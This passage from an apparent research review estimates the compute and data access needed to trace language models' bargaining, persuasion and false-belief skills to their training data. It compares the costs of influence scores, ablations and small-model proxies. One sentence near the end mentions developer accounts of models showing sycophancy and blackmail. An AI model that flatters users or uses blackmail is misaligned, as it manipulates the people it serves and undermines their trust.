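If the gap persisted, the negotiation text would have provided something that this reinforcement learning could not. If the gap closed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the second model might have learned the same strategies from other text. The researchers would also have to tune the learning rate separately for each model, or they could mistake the effect of poor tuning for the effect of the missing text.

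## Cost and feasibility at frontier scale

The bargaining test just proposed requires pretraining two models, which costs far more than the later stages of training. Researchers usually estimate the compute a training run needs, in arithmetic operations, as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, as Tice and colleagues did in their study of writing about AI, therefore takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

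### What the published experiments cost

Each of those runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor (GPU) developers commonly use to train language models. At $35,000 per run, that is $1.75 per GPU-hour. The table shows the cost of three other studies at the same price.

| Study | Largest model | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sindlinger and colleagues, influence scores for grammar and facts | GPT-2 medium, about 350 million parameters | 1,730 | $3,000 |
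| Tice and colleagues, one pretraining run | 6.9 billion parameters | 20,000 | $35,000 |
| Matlin and colleagues, influence scores and unlearning for social reasoning | 7 billion parameters | 37,000 | $65,000 |
| Magnusson and colleagues, 1,050 models on 25 corpora | 1 billion parameters | 820,000 | $1.4 million |

The first figure includes failed runs. Repeating only the reported experiments would take about 730 hours. Some of those hours were also on a cheaper processor, so the actual cost was probably lower.

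Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining. Tice and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, 0.7% of the number used in pretraining, which implies about 150 GPU-hours. Even the largest model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to imitate persuasive conversations would have needed little compute. If their roughly 9,000 conversations averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them with 405 billion parameters would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 0.2% of the 6.9-billion-parameter pretraining run. Their other method, selecting replies with a reward model, uses extra compute for every reply, because the model has to write at least 12 candidates for each one it sends.

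In persuasion research, paying participants can cost more than computing. Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations averaging nine minutes, or about 13,700 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $12 an hour, this would cost $164,000, nearly as much as five pretraining runs of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In ablations, training the models costs more than paying participants. The persuasion ablation proposed earlier needs 40 pretrained models and about 15,500 listeners. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, training would cost $1.4 million, while paying each listener for 15 minutes would cost less than $50,000.

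### Where the compute goes in an influence study

Matlin and colleagues give a breakdown of their 37,000 hours, converted to the equivalent on an H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory:

| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Sorting the corpus by topic and format | 8,000 |
| Computing gradients for 5.68 million documents | 20,000 |
| Estimating the curvature | 192 |
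| Computing gradients for the benchmark questions | 20 |
| Trial runs and calibration | 1,500 |
| Unlearning | 6,000 |
| Testing the models | 500 |

The steps add up to slightly less than the total because the researchers rounded it up.

Computing the document gradients took the most computation, but researchers only have to do it once per model. Preparing the questions from six benchmarks took another 20 hours, and the scoring ran on ordinary processors. Anyone with the stored gradients could trace results on another social test to the training data with very little extra computation. The gradients take up only about 44 gigabytes, but the paper's list of released materials includes the averaged scores but not the gradients, so other researchers may have to recompute them.

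In principle, computing gradients takes as much compute as training on the same text once. By the formula, computing them for the sample's 10.5 billion tokens should have taken about 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations, 2% of the compute in one of Tice and colleagues' training runs. But the gradient computation and the training run each took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the gradients took roughly 50 times as many GPU-hours per token.

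Matlin and colleagues do not explain why their gradient computation ran so much slower than ordinary training. A likely reason is that training requires only the sum of the gradients over a large batch of text, which GPUs compute efficiently, while attribution requires computing and compressing a separate gradient for every document. At the speed of ordinary training, a gradient pass over all of the roughly 6 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's training mix would take about 220,000 GPU-hours and cost $390,000. At the study's actual speed, it would take more than 11 million GPU-hours and cost about $20 million. The study's sample covered less than 0.2% of those tokens.

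A full gradient pass is possible with a smaller corpus. Chang and colleagues scored all 160 billion tokens of the text used to train their 8-billion-parameter model. The model had trained on that text twice, so the gradient pass should in principle have needed half as much compute as training.

### Extrapolating to a frontier model

Hackenburg and colleagues use an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok-3, a model that xAI released in 2025. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. This is about 20,000 times the compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter run. At the same price and efficiency, that much compute would take about 400 million GPU-hours and cost about $700 million. The newest models have probably used more compute.

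A developer would train one frontier-scale model anyway, so an ablation would require at least one extra training run, and several more to measure how much results vary between random seeds. Finding out where bargaining skill comes from is very unlikely to justify those extra runs.

Influence scores are much more affordable at this scale. If a frontier model uses a trillion parameters for each token, computing gradients for 10.5 billion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²² operations, or 0.014% of Grok-3's training compute. Even if this ran 50 times less efficiently than training, it would cost about $5 million, or 0.7% of the cost of training Grok-3. But the developer would get predictions based on only a tiny sample of the corpus, and could not check them by retraining the full model.

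### Cheaper influence scores

Sampling can miss rare documents. Matlin and colleagues mostly took equal numbers from each kind of text, which ensures that rare kinds are included but can still leave out rare documents within a common kind. Each of the 44 million documents in their largest bin had a 1 in 4,400 chance of being scored. If a hundred of them explained negotiation unusually well, the sample would probably contain none.

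Compressing gradients mainly saves storage. At two bytes per parameter, the full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing one for each of the 5.68 million documents would take about 80 million gigabytes. Compression reduced each gradient to about 8 kilobytes. At that size, even Dolma 3's 1.26 billion distinct documents would need about 10,000 gigabytes. Storage is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but compression adds error to the scores and still requires computing every gradient first.

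Free software has made these methods easier to use. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that spreads the work over many machines and saves the gradients to disk for reuse. It includes the first open-source versions of TrackStar and of two trajectory methods, SOURCE and MAGIC. Matlin and colleagues used the library, as did Sindlinger and colleagues.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer library that reduces the storage and computation needed to handle each gradient. The library can store the two signals per token that K-FAC also uses, instead of the gradient they produce. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million entries, while the two signals have 8,192 numbers per token. A 512-token document therefore needs 4.2 million numbers, a quarter as many. Above 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller.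 For each layer and operation, the library chooses the form it estimates will need less computation. This choice adds no error because the signals determine the gradient exactly. The documents in Matlin and colleagues' sample average about 1,850 tokens, so storing the signals would save little space for layers of this size.

Liu and colleagues report that their library runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing one, and they ran several methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using only four H200 GPUs. The speed test used 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. It shows that the gradients of a very large model fit in memory, which is a real advance, but a pretraining corpus is millions of times larger than that sample. They compared attribution scores with the results of retraining on models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 512 even shorter sequences.

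*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's answers to training examples without computing a separate gradient for every document. It assigns the examples to as many as 1,000 overlapping groups and learns a small correction for each group that makes the model better at predicting that group's text. To trace an answer, it applies each correction in turn, records how the answer's loss changes, and looks for a small set of examples that would explain the pattern. In pretraining tests on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE was over 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives and better predicted the results of retraining.

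The speed depends on only a few examples mattering for each answer. With n examples in total, of which k matter, the number of groups has to grow roughly in proportion to:

k × ln(n / k)

For 11.4 million examples, this is about 620 groups if 50 examples matter and about 39,000 if 5,000 do. Facts may depend on only a few examples, but social skills probably draw on many documents that each contribute a little. In that case, using only 1,000 groups would tend to attribute the skill to a few of those documents and miss the rest.

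### Cheaper training experiments

Researchers can also leave most of pretraining unchanged and change only the data near the end. Tice and colleagues' midtraining stage used 50 billion tokens, so repeating only that stage takes about 1,800 GPU-hours and costs $3,200. Midtraining is an even smaller share of Olmo 3's tokens, about 1.7%. The same share of a run at Grok-3's scale would cost about $12 million. But text added late can have a different effect from the same text spread throughout training, as happened with the negative documents about AI.

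Running several experiments in the same training run also saves compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their ten-experiment design with a model of 2.7 billion parameters. If that model also trained on 210 billion tokens, the run took about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. At Tice and colleagues' efficiency, that is some 3,000 GPU-hours, or 300 per experiment. Experiments can share a run this way only if the changes they test are small and unrelated.

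### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

The most common way to cut costs is to run the experiment on a small model and assume that a large one would respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, including single sources such as Wikipedia, and comparing the models' losses on six sets of test text.

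Datasets that gave the 760-million-parameter model a lower loss generally did the same for a 57-million-parameter model, which needed 175 times less compute. The smallest models, which needed 370 times less compute, still predicted the larger model's results well on four of the tests, but less well on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated with the large model's. This is encouraging for social reasoning, on which small models often perform at chance, because it suggests that their losses could still be informative.

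However, the ten datasets differed greatly. Removing one genre from a corpus is a much smaller change, and small models may not predict its effect as well. The largest model was also tiny by current standards. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On one image collection, attribution scores from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's behaviour almost as well as its own scores. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.19 and 0.21, both of which are low. When they used small language models to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink once the small model used a quarter of the large one's compute.

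Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora that are closer to what developers use. They ranked the corpora by how well models with 150 million parameters trained on them did on ten tests, then checked the ranking against models with a billion parameters. The ranking from the small models was right for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of corpora. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a large one.

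The success rate of small experiments varied a lot between tests. On some, including SocialIQA, they were uninformative below a certain amount of compute and gradually improved above it. Scoring models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, separated the corpora widely on SocialIQA even with 150-million-parameter models. It also made results predictable on two programming tests that had been too hard for small models. For two mathematics tests, it worked only when the researchers also used probability to measure the large models.

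Ablations on small models may be a poor guide to a skill that appears only in large ones. A small model's loss on a false-belief story may fall because it was trained on more stories, while a large model's may fall because it tracks what the characters know. Their losses would then move together, but the same ablation could affect the skill differently in each. A trend among small models can also reverse in larger ones, as OLMo 2's scores on one kind of false-belief question did.

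Persuasion may be easier to study in small models, because it rose fairly steadily with compute across Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation-trained models, which ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. But the larger models also made more accurate claims, so factual text might matter more for persuasion in large models than in small ones.

To study false-belief reasoning, researchers could skip the small model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the least that OLMo 2 needed to beat chance, takes about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or 11,000 GPU-hours at Tice and colleagues' efficiency. Three runs with a chosen kind of text and three without it would cost about $116,000, less than twice as much as the influence study of SocialIQA, but could detect only a large effect.

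### Access to models and data

Even with unlimited compute, outside researchers can trace a model's social skills to real training documents only if the developer has released those documents. Many developers publish a model's weights without its training data.

| What the developer releases | Examples | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Olmo 3, Pythia | Score real training documents, repeat part of pretraining, fine-tune |
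| Weights only | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | Fine-tune, score fine-tuning data, examine the model's internals |
| Access through an online service | GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | Test and prompt, select among replies, sometimes fine-tune through the developer |

With only a model's weights, researchers can compute the gradient for any text they choose. They could score Dolma's documents with a Llama model, for example, but the scores would only show how the model would respond to further training on those documents, not whether or how often it had already trained on them. Matlin and colleagues describe an earlier unlearning study that had to use substitute datasets because the developer had not published the real ones, and warn that substitutes may differ from the actual training data. Without the training data, nobody outside the developers can trace most of the persuasion and bargaining results described earlier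 to the pretraining documents behind them.

The fully open models are also much smaller than frontier models. Training the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, 400 times less than the estimate for Grok-3. Tracing studies of social reasoning have so far used the 7-billion-parameter version.

Developers can trace their own models' behaviour to training data. Grosse and colleagues did so at Anthropic in 2023, as did Chang and colleagues at Google with TrackStar, although they trained their model for research. In the more recent accounts of sycophancy, goblins and blackmail, OpenAI and Anthropic used other methods. These methods suit behaviour that begins in post-training, where there is less data and a developer can often repeat the stage.

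Whether developers will pay for attribution probably depends on how much it improves their next model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better decisions about pretraining data than other methods at the same cost. It also notes that the examples that have influenced a model most so far may not be the best ones to train it on next. If a set of negotiations has already taught a model to trade concessions, more negotiations like them may add little. A cheap classifier that finds useful new text could then be worth more to the developer than an accurate account of where the skill came from.
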